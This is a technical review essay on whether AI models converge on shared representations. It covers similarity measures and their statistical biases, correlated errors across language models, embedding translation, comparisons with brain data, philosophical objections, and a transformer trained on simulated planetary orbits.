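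Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same medium. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, because the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This reason is sensible, but they chose the measure after another had shown little. They also tried a range of measures from CKA to something close to the neighbour score, and the trend became clearer as the measures considered fewer neighbours.

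### Better models share more neighbours

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places. They rated each model on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. With $k=10$, models that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than models that solved few were. Training data may explain part of this. Sixty of the models were fairly small networks trained on a wide assortment of image collections, some of them synthetic, and these networks might well differ just because they learned from such different pictures.

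The researchers compared vision and language models using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the vision models differed in size and training method. A language model produces a list of numbers for every token at every layer, so they averaged over the tokens, compared each layer of one model with each layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

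Language models that were better at predicting web text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also agreed more with language models. Agreement was highest for the CLIP vision models, which learn from images and their captions, and it fell after further training to classify images.

The scores reached only about 0.16, however. On average, the two models shared 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Short captions are one possible cause, since their earlier test found higher scores for longer captions.

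### What mismatched captions would score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a larger model can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to any other model.

One factor is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. When width is large compared with the number of items, accidental matches add up and raise the chance level of CKA. For example, if one model assigns 768 random numbers to each of 1,024 items and another assigns 1,024 random numbers to each, their CKA will be about 0.46 even though they have nothing in common. If the second model assigns 8,192 numbers, as the largest LLaMA model in these comparisons does, CKA rises to about 0.62. The numbers in a real network are correlated with each other, which lowers these figures, but more width still tends to raise them. The chance level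 of the neighbour score does not depend on width.

Depth also inflates scores when researchers report the maximum across all pairs of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 accidental scores is usually higher than the highest of 100. This affects every measure, including the neighbour score. Bigger models are usually wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth can both look like convergence.

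To correct for them, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph was paired with the caption of another, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this several hundred times. Let $\tau$ be the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

so anything that shuffled captions could easily produce counts as zero, and perfect agreement still counts as 1. If the real captions give a CKA of 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.25. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, becoming 0.14.

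The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues had used. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's rank in predicting text from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already removes the effect of width, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For the neighbour score with $k=10$, it went from 0.85 to 0.84.

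After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above the shuffles on both kinds of measure. Some global agreement therefore remains, but it no longer grows much with the language model's ability.

Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on the exact distances between very close items. For most pairs of models, the score was no higher than chance. Models therefore agree on which items are near each other but not on the exact distances between them. The researchers propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same full geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

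### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Those neighbourhoods become more local as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia items and then 15 million images and captions from the web. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with an OpenLLaMA language model. At $k=10$ the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among the 15 million. At $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

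This happens because a fixed $k$ becomes a finer test as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the original thousand items but only the closest 0.00007% of the 15 million in the largest collection. Suppose the query is a photograph of a car. The original collection may contain only a dozen cars, so both models will pick most of them. The largest contains thousands, so the vision model can find ten cars in the same pose while the language model finds ten captions that name the same make. Both sets of neighbours are better matches than before, but they no longer overlap.

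If $k$ grows in proportion to the collection, the test stays equally coarse. At $k=n/100$, each model selects 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million. These fill roughly the same region around the query as ten neighbours did among 1,024, so the share of neighbours the models have in common should stay about the same, and Koepke and colleagues found that it did.

Any two models might fail a fine enough test, so the researchers ran the same test on pairs of models from one medium. As the collection grew to a million, the score at $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Models of the same family and medium share much besides the world they describe, which could explain their agreement. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently, also held up far better than the score for any pair across media.

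The fall remained when the researchers chose the best layers again for each collection size, and when they tried other vision and language models, so it was not due to an unlucky choice of either. Replacing the captions of the million Wikipedia items with descriptions of nearly 500 words each raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

Relative to chance, though, agreement is higher in the larger collection. The original 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level, while 0.008 among 15 million items is thousands of times the chance level. A photograph's caption evidently carries a good deal of information about which other photographs resemble it. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so convergence should be judged by the distance from 1. That is the right measure for the claim that networks share a representation, but the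 comparison with chance is the relevant one for the weaker claim that their representations carry related information.

A further experiment revealed a flaw in the score. When the researchers gave each caption up to 12 generated pictures, the score at $k=10$ dropped from 0.119 to 0.012. This happened because a picture's nearest neighbours were other pictures for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours were still captions describing something else. CKA hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop reflects the measure and not the models. A large web collection also contains many pictures that would fit nearly the same caption, so the flaw may account for part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008.

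### Does the gain from better language models continue?

The trend that Huh and colleagues reported also depends on how coarse the test is. In the collection of a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at $k=10$, but they still did at $k=n/100$.

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 items and tested 55 language models. They fitted a straight line relating language ability to agreement with vision in the 19 models that Huh and colleagues had used, and checked whether it predicted the agreement of 36 newer models. When they measured ability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average agreement for each one. The newer models were more able, but their agreement with vision had levelled off.

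Part of the trend did continue on two tests that are closer to what language models are trained to do. Compared with guessing the average, the line reduced the squared error by 49% when ability was measured by predicting Wikipedia text, and by 30% when it was measured by commonsense sentence completion. When the researchers used corrected global measures instead of the neighbour score, the line failed on all the tests.

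The newest of these language models date from 2025, but the vision models they were compared with did not improve alongside them. Agreement may have levelled off because a fixed vision model limits how far it can rise. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, at lengths from one sentence to more than a thousand words. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement measured by CKA, which mainly reflects a few broad directions in which the items vary, was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision models. It was only 51–58% as high by a stricter measure, which compares how two models rank the distances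 between all pairs of items.

These gaps support the researchers' view that images and text organise detail differently, but some of the detail appears to be shared. When they applied the ranking measure separately within each category, such as photographs of a single breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% as high as agreement between vision models.

### Shared relations, different distances

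*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the conclusion that only local structure converges. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. Either difference could explain why the neighbour score keeps its trend after correction and CKA loses it.

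Separating the two required a global measure that ignores distances. The measure used was based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. Across 204 pairs of the same kind, and after the shuffling correction, this score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

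They then made both measures sensitive to distance. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a credit of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_V-\log d_L|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_V$ and $d_L$ are its lengths in the vision and language models, and $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. A link with equal lengths always gets full credit.

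| Strictness, τ | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because the formula can only lower them. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17% on average. Whether that is poor agreement depends on how much the lengths vary in the first place, and distances between items are often quite similar in representations with hundreds of numbers.

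The better evidence is that the rise in both scores with model size also flattened as the test became stricter. The local (neighbour) and global (tree) scores behaved differently only under extremely strict tests. At $\tau=0.0001$, 90% of the model pairs still scored above the shuffles on the neighbour score, compared with 40% on the tree score. You et al. found the same pattern between video and language models.

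It is less clear that the tree is a good test of global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour. Although the tree connects the whole collection, a high correlation between its score and the neighbour score is therefore not very surprising.

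### Where the critics differ

Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues disagree about what agreement survives the correction. Gröger and colleagues found shared local neighbourhoods, but they used ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues consider this a coarse test, so they see the "local" agreement that survives and the "global" agreement that fades as two views of the same broad categories. The experiment with 15 million items supports this reading. The Aristotelian hypothesis fits the data if "local" means the closest hundredth of a collection, but much smaller neighbourhoods show very little agreement across media.

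You et al. dispute a different part of the Aristotelian account, the claim that CKA loses the trend because it is a global measure. They make a good case that its dependence on distances matters more, and the failure of the very local version of CKA supports them. But they also used only 1,024 items. In a large collection, the tree's nearest-neighbour links would probably do no better than the score at $k=1$, which fell to 0.001, so I expect the overlap between trees to collapse too. Nobody has yet reported that test.

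Studies also appear to conflict over whether convergence continues. Both studies that found a robust rise in shared relations used 12 language models from the original three families. Koepke and colleagues found the levelling off mainly in newer models, so agreement may have risen for a time and then stopped rising.

The measurements support the claim that good vision models and good language models divide the world into similar broad groups, and that this similarity grew as language models improved, at least until recently. They don't show that the two kinds of model are approaching a single geometry. The weaker version of the hypothesis may still be true: agreement could rise to a limit set by the information that images and text share. But that version would need an explanation for why agreement stops improving once descriptions reach 100 to 250 words, when longer ones can still add visual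 detail.

Low scores also don't show whether the models encode the same hidden variables, because two networks whose representations differ only by a linear transformation can still get low values on the neighbour score, on CKA and on the tree. Measures based on canonical correlation avoid this problem. Gröger and colleagues applied one to DINOv2 and the 12 language models, and after the correction, the measured agreement no longer rose with the language models' ability either.

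## Whether agreement between models is evidence of truth

Whether close agreement between two models is a reason to believe them depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong.

Imagine that each model tries to find the hidden structure behind a data set. Each finds the true structure with probability 0.6 and otherwise settles on one of ten wrong ones, all equally likely. If their results are independent, both find the truth with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both settle on the same wrong structure with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

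$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.016}\approx 0.96.$$

If the models always make the same errors, however, they always agree but are still right only 60% of the time. An observer learns no more from two such models, or even fifty, than from one.

Even a little dependence between models makes their agreement weaker evidence. If the second model repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong, in a tenth of cases and works independently in the rest, the chance that a shared answer is right drops from 96% to 88%. If it repeats the answer in half of cases, the chance is 70%.

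Separately trained models can also make the same errors without any copying. Suppose the models go wrong independently, but every error produces the same wrong structure, perhaps because both have an inductive bias towards a simple but false explanation. Agreement then raises the probability that they are right only to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Where the data cannot identify the structure, models with the same bias will agree whatever the truth is.

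### Fifty-nine models of matter

Models of molecules, materials and proteins are useful for checking for shared errors because they receive very different descriptions of the same things. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last hidden layers of 59 such models, including a few general language models.

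On small molecules, some string-based and atom-based models agreed more strongly than any of the language and vision models that Huh and colleagues had compared. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the molecules in that data set were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings already contained most of the relevant information. Sequence-based and structure-based protein models agreed almost twice as strongly as the best such pairs for small molecules.

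On materials similar to their training data, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. But on these materials, two models with the same training data and different architectures were more alike than two with the same architecture and different data, so some of the convergence may come from shared data. The energies in that data come from approximate quantum calculations, and models that learn them perfectly will also agree on those calculations' errors.

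The researchers then gave the models larger and more complex molecules, of a kind that most of the atom-based models had not been trained on. They compared the models' representations of these molecules using information imbalance, which measures how well closeness in one representation predicts closeness in another. They measured it in both directions, which can show whether one representation contains information that the other lacks.

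On the familiar materials, the weaker models each had largely different information. This fits the Anna Karenina scenario, in which each failure is different. On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models did poorly but had nearly the same information, which left out features needed to describe those molecules accurately. The models now grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Presumably, when a network has learned no features for a structure, its information comes from whatever its architecture computes for any input.

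The result here also depends on the measure. Agreement about nearest neighbours was higher on the familiar materials, but agreement about overall arrangement was higher on the unfamiliar molecules. A researcher who used only a global measure would therefore have found the most agreement on the inputs that were least familiar to the models.

Disagreement between models can also be informative. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspected that it had found a narrow solution. Orb V3, whose representations are closer to the rest, does substantially better on a broader chemical benchmark. They propose judging a model's generality by both its accuracy and its similarity to other accurate models. This is sensible, but one outlier is weak evidence for it.

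### Language models that choose the same wrong answers

Researchers can directly measure how often language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

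Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, and one model's chance of erring doesn't depend on whether the other errs. Agreement would raise the probability of a correct answer to 87% if they chose wrong options at random, but only to 79% if they chose the same wrong option at the measured rate. Real models also tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers the figure further.

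Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. The questions themselves may explain some of this overlap. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and some answer keys are probably faulty, so good models agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. As models improve, questions with faulty keys make up more of their remaining "errors". Whatever their cause, shared errors are a problem when one model is used to grade another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grading model, because the errors they shared with it were marked correct.

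Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared the models' internal representations. The representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed than on problems that most of them solved (a CKA similarity of 0.897 against 0.830). Two much larger models showed a similar gap.

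The size of these scores means little, because with only about 200 problems in each group, random representations of 3,000 numbers would score about 0.94. But the neighbour score is also higher for the failed problems (0.645) than for the solved ones (0.584). This pattern is clear only for science and misconceptions. It almost vanishes for common sense and reverses in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. This explanation is the contravariance principle again, but they arrived at it only after seeing the result.

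Pairs of untrained networks, with random weights, had a neighbour score of 0.592, whereas trained pairs scored 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models diverge. That seems premature, because untrained networks have learned nothing and can agree only about surface features of the text. Training may replace that agreement with a smaller amount of more meaningful agreement. Still, a high score between two language models is weak evidence of shared knowledge until someone subtracts the score that untrained models would get. Gröger and colleagues corrected their scores for images and captions by shuffling the items, but shuffling would not remove this baseline, because untrained networks given the same text really do agree about it.

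Usama and Chang also found that models agreed much less in the layers after the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. CKA fell from 0.875 to 0.274. They take this to mean that models encode questions similarly and then answer them differently.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It compares how small changes to a model's representation affect its output, and language models from different families were fairly similar (CKA of 0.78). Adding a suitable vector to a representation can steer a model towards a concept, and such vectors partly transferred between models. A single rotation, fitted on some words, steered models towards other concepts 81–92% as strongly as the best linear map. Between language models and vision models trained without text, though, a transferred vector had only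 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. These tests mainly used single words, so language models may well be similar in how a concept influences their output but differ in how they reason through a problem.

### Translation without a dictionary

The best evidence that models share detailed structure comes from text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's vectors into another's without knowing which vectors came from the same text.

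The researchers gave the two models separate sets of a million passages each, with no passage in both. They then trained a translator, called vec2vec, to meet several conditions. A second network must be unable to tell translated vectors from the target model's own. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must return the original. Passages that were similar before translation must stay similar afterwards. The researchers tested removing conditions on one pair of models, and dropping any one of the main conditions reduced the success rate to zero.

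Researchers tested the translation on new passages by checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the target model was the same passage. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, it was in 82–100% of cases, compared with 0% without translation.

Successfully matching two models' vectors without known pairs is stronger evidence than a high similarity score or a mapping fitted to known pairs, because the only clue is the shape of the two clouds of vectors. Similarly, someone could align two unlabelled maps of the same country if its towns formed a distinctive enough pattern, but there would be no correct way to align maps of two different countries.

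*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that the translation between models' vectors can be very simple. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches clusters across models using the pattern of similarities among each model's clusters, and then refines a linear map that is close to a rotation. It performed as well as or better than the original vec2vec, which Dar describes as unstable and demanding a lot of compute, and used 60,000 passages instead of two million.

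However, when Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages and applied it to medical records, its success rate between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating into the space of CLIP, which learned partly from images, succeeded at most 35% of the time. For one pair of models, cutting one model's training passages from a million to 10,000 lowered the success rate from 92% to 1%. They also had to train vec2vec several times and keep the best run. A translation counts as successful if its vector is closer to the right passage's vector than to those of the other candidates, so the two geometries need not match exactly.

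Both methods also assume that the two sets of passages come from the same source. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models trained with the same objective on the same medium. The models learned from text by largely the same population of writers, so they could share those writers' mistakes. Successful translation shows that the agreement is real and detailed, but translation would work just as well if both models had learned the same false beliefs.

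There is some evidence of the same kind across media. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a survey by Ramidi and Scharp (2026), reports that Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to ten category names without any paired examples and got 51% right, where guessing gives 10%.

### Comparisons with the brain

A human brain offers a more independent comparison than another network trained on web data, because it has different hardware and learns from light, sound and movement. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. Most gave a person and a model the same text, sounds or pictures, and tested whether a linear map from the model's representation could predict the person's brain responses.

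Agreement between models can be evidence of truth, to a degree. Several studies found that larger models predict brain responses better. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, but some of the results they report count against it. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a linear map more parameters to fit. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and shape, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already predicts brain responses about as well as one trained on billions. If convergence continued with scale, we would expect the extra data to improve the predictions.

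Brain responses can be translated from one person to another without paired examples. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They trained a separate encoder on each person's scans, then found rotations between the resulting spaces using photographs that no two people had both seen. On 515 new photographs that everyone had seen, they could match one person's translated response to another person's response to the same photograph 82% of the time (chance is 0.2%). The encoders all had the same design and training objective, which may account for some of the match.

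Artificial networks matched the brain less well, even though the researchers used paired examples to fit the maps between them. The best distance-preserving map from a network to a brain picked the right photograph 29% of the time. A more flexible linear map raised this to 51% for the vision model DINOv2. So the networks contain much of the information that the brain uses, but apparently arrange it differently.

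The sources of evidence are not fully independent either. People choose what to photograph, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so imitation would produce some resemblance to human brains. DINOv2 provides better evidence in this respect because it learned without captions.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains the similarities between models without assuming a universal representation. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee can't see red, but it can see ultraviolet, so it can use patterns on flowers that are invisible to people. On this account, two systems agree to the extent that their senses, goals and experience overlap. Koepke and colleagues use the same idea to describe image and text models.

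The two accounts interpret disagreement differently. If there is one best representation, differences from it should be errors, each with its own cause. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences, and they find many. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks recognise objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The comparison with bees is weaker evidence, since Huh and colleagues already exempt systems with one narrow purpose. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that more capacity and data might in theory remove such differences, but they doubt it.

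### What the shared structure is about

Several philosophical papers of 2026 accept that models agree and dispute what follows. Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses that Huh and colleagues run together:

- Representations from different media share a structure.
- The shared structure is growing.
- It represents the world accurately.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the *fundamental* structure of reality.

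The other four claims depend on the first, but none of them follows from it. Ramidi and Scharp defend the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the three in between.

Their main counterexample is dragons. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours in their embeddings, such as the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons also lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. The embeddings therefore share structure about something that does not exist. They make a similar point about sensations. If a person warms one hand, cools the other and then puts both into the same water, it will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so words like "hot" may describe people's responses more than the water.

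Huh and colleagues have a reasonable reply, because their notion of an "event" is broad enough to include a storyteller's choice of monster. People who tell stories about dragons are part of the process that generates text, so a model of that process should represent those stories. This preserves the statistical claim but shows how modest it is. A model can represent what people write very accurately and still be wrong about the things they describe, so two models that agree on a common misconception may both be accurate about what people write.

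*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed about minds. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". A record of when the state is active can't settle which. Finding the same state in a second network can't settle it either, because that network may also respond to badly lit horses.

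Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state, so researchers have to trace how a network uses its representations. One of Usama and Chang's experiments shows why this matters. They trained a probe to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the probe was 66% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome gives 63%. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers changed. The models shared little information about correctness, and they seem to have hardly used it to produce their answers.

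*Reality and Practice* objects that the mathematics fixes only relations in the data, not a reality behind them. It offers another reading, based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and words and pictures fit together because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical constraints. In this reading, models converge on a snapshot of human practice, which will change as the practice does. In a related measurement, *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three media, using a neighbour score that can differ with the direction of comparison, and finds that the other two media converge towards language.

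Human practice can't be the whole explanation, because the atom-based models in Edamadaka and colleagues' study were trained on calculations about atoms, without any text, and still became more alike as they improved. The laws of physics constrain those calculations far more tightly than habits of speech do.

Landau and Keren describe a weaker reading of the hypothesis that none of these objections refutes, in which different models may converge towards a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. On this reading, agreement between two models trained on web text is evidence about the process that produces web text. It is evidence about diseases or planets only to the extent that the people who wrote the text were right about them.

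## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Researchers write the rules of a simulated world, so they can compare a network with those rules instead of with other networks. Vafa and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiment with planetary orbits.

They simulated 10 million solar systems. Each had one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times as heavy as the sun, and the planets did not pull on each other. They recorded the positions of the stars and planets at regular intervals, a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which gave them about 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million adjustable numbers on these tokens to predict the next position.

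For solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the true positions. When the network continued an orbit for 100 steps, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

In Newton's mechanics, the future of a planet and its star depends on six numbers: the two masses, two numbers for relative position and two for relative velocity. These six numbers are the true state, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network relied on them.

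### How the inductive bias probe works

A network that organises its inputs by the true state should still do so when it learns something new. The inductive bias probe tests this with many small, artificial tasks.

For each task, Vafa and colleagues draw 50 sets of random weights and keep the set that best preserves the distances between states. They use these weights to compute a weighted sum of the six numbers for one point on each of 100 tracks. They then fine-tune (further train) a copy of the original network on these 100 labelled points, and the copy predicts the value for tracks without labels. They do this for 100 tasks, which produces 100 different copies.

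They don't score these predictions for accuracy, because many functions fit 100 points. Instead, they check which inputs the copies treat alike. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the score for a pair of inputs is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2.$$

It is zero if every copy gives the two inputs the same value, and negative otherwise.

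The benchmark is a simple learner that gets the same tasks but receives the six numbers directly. Suppose one track consists of weekly positions and another of half-yearly ones, but both end in the same state. The benchmark learner receives identical inputs for both, so it gives identical answers on every task. A network that relies on the state should do the same, even though the two token sequences are very different.

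If the network generalised in the same way as the benchmark, their scores would match across all pairs, but the network's were far off. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also found weaknesses when they applied the probe to networks trained on Othello games and on movement along a line.

### A different law of gravity for every sample

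They also fine-tuned the network on a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between the planet and its star:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. For the eight planets of our solar system, the network received the true size and direction of the force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. A benchmark that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

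A larger test used the size of the force alone, with 9,000 solar systems for fine-tuning and 1,000 for testing. Vafa and colleagues then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions:

| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions | Formula fitted to the benchmark's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
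| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |

Three of the transformer's five formulas don't even contain the distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is more than the evidence supports. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the samples should differ only by chance. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions, and the search returns whichever formula happens to fit each sample slightly better. The comparison with the benchmark is still evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, because the same search found that law all five times when the predictions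 did follow it.

### Asking language models instead

An appendix reports a small test of three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and an "outcome" for ten of them. They had to fill in the remaining outcomes. The prompt did not mention that the outcomes were forces.

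Someone who recognises the inverse-square law can predict the outcome at other positions from one labelled point. In the example prompt, the planet starts near (−26.06, −7.01), where the squared distance from the sun is 728 and the outcome is 0.0000291. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the outcome should be 0.0000291 × 728/657, or about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to them and got $F\propto m_1$ for o3 and Gemini, and $F\propto 1/(m_2-0.50)$ for Claude. Neither formula contains the distance, so both imply a constant force along a track.

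The result is weak evidence about what the models had learned. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so the hard part was recognising that it applied to unlabelled numbers and then calculating hundreds of values in text. In two of the five systems, the true force varied by only a few percent, so a constant was a fairly good answer. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

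### Whether a track reveals a planet's mass

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its track hardly does. Dividing the force by the planet's mass, $m_1$, gives its acceleration, $Gm_2/r^2$, which does not depend on $m_1$. Earth and a pebble on the same orbit would move the same way, although the forces on them differ enormously. A planet's mass could affect the tracks only through the planet's pull on other planets, which the simulation left out, or on the star, which barely moves in these systems.

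The star's mass, by contrast, can be calculated from a planet's orbit, because it sets how fast planets go round. In solar masses, it equals the cube of the orbit's size in astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the sun) divided by the square of the orbit's period in years. A planet that circles at 4 AU once every 4 years must orbit a star of 64/16 = 4 solar masses.

Planet masses in the simulation ranged over a factor of 10,000, so no network could have worked out the size of the force from the orbits alone, even if it had learned the law of gravity. That part of the test would be unfair unless the network were given more information.

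Vafa and colleagues gave the network some help by adding two labelled points from every test track to the fine-tuning data. Since $Fr^2$ is constant along a track, a single label fixes the unknown masses, leaving only the distance to work out. But the network receives these labels only as training examples, so it has to store a separate constant for each of thousands of tracks. The benchmark learner has a large advantage unrelated to understanding gravity, because it receives the planet's mass as an input every time.

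The other tests are fairer. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each track was 1. This cancels both masses and leaves only the direction to the sun and the relative distance, but the network still did badly. In the main probe, the planet's mass is only one of six numbers in the state.

They also repeated the experiment with 10 million pairs of bodies of similar mass, which circle a shared centre. Both masses can be worked out from these tracks. If one body stays three times as far from the centre as the other, it has a third of the other's mass, and the period gives their total mass. The new network also failed the probe, even with two labelled points per track, and the formula fitted to its force predictions was $m_1/e^r$. So the missing mass makes one of the tests too hard but does not explain the overall failure.

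### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins is a separate token, which the network initially represents with a random list of 768 numbers. Before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

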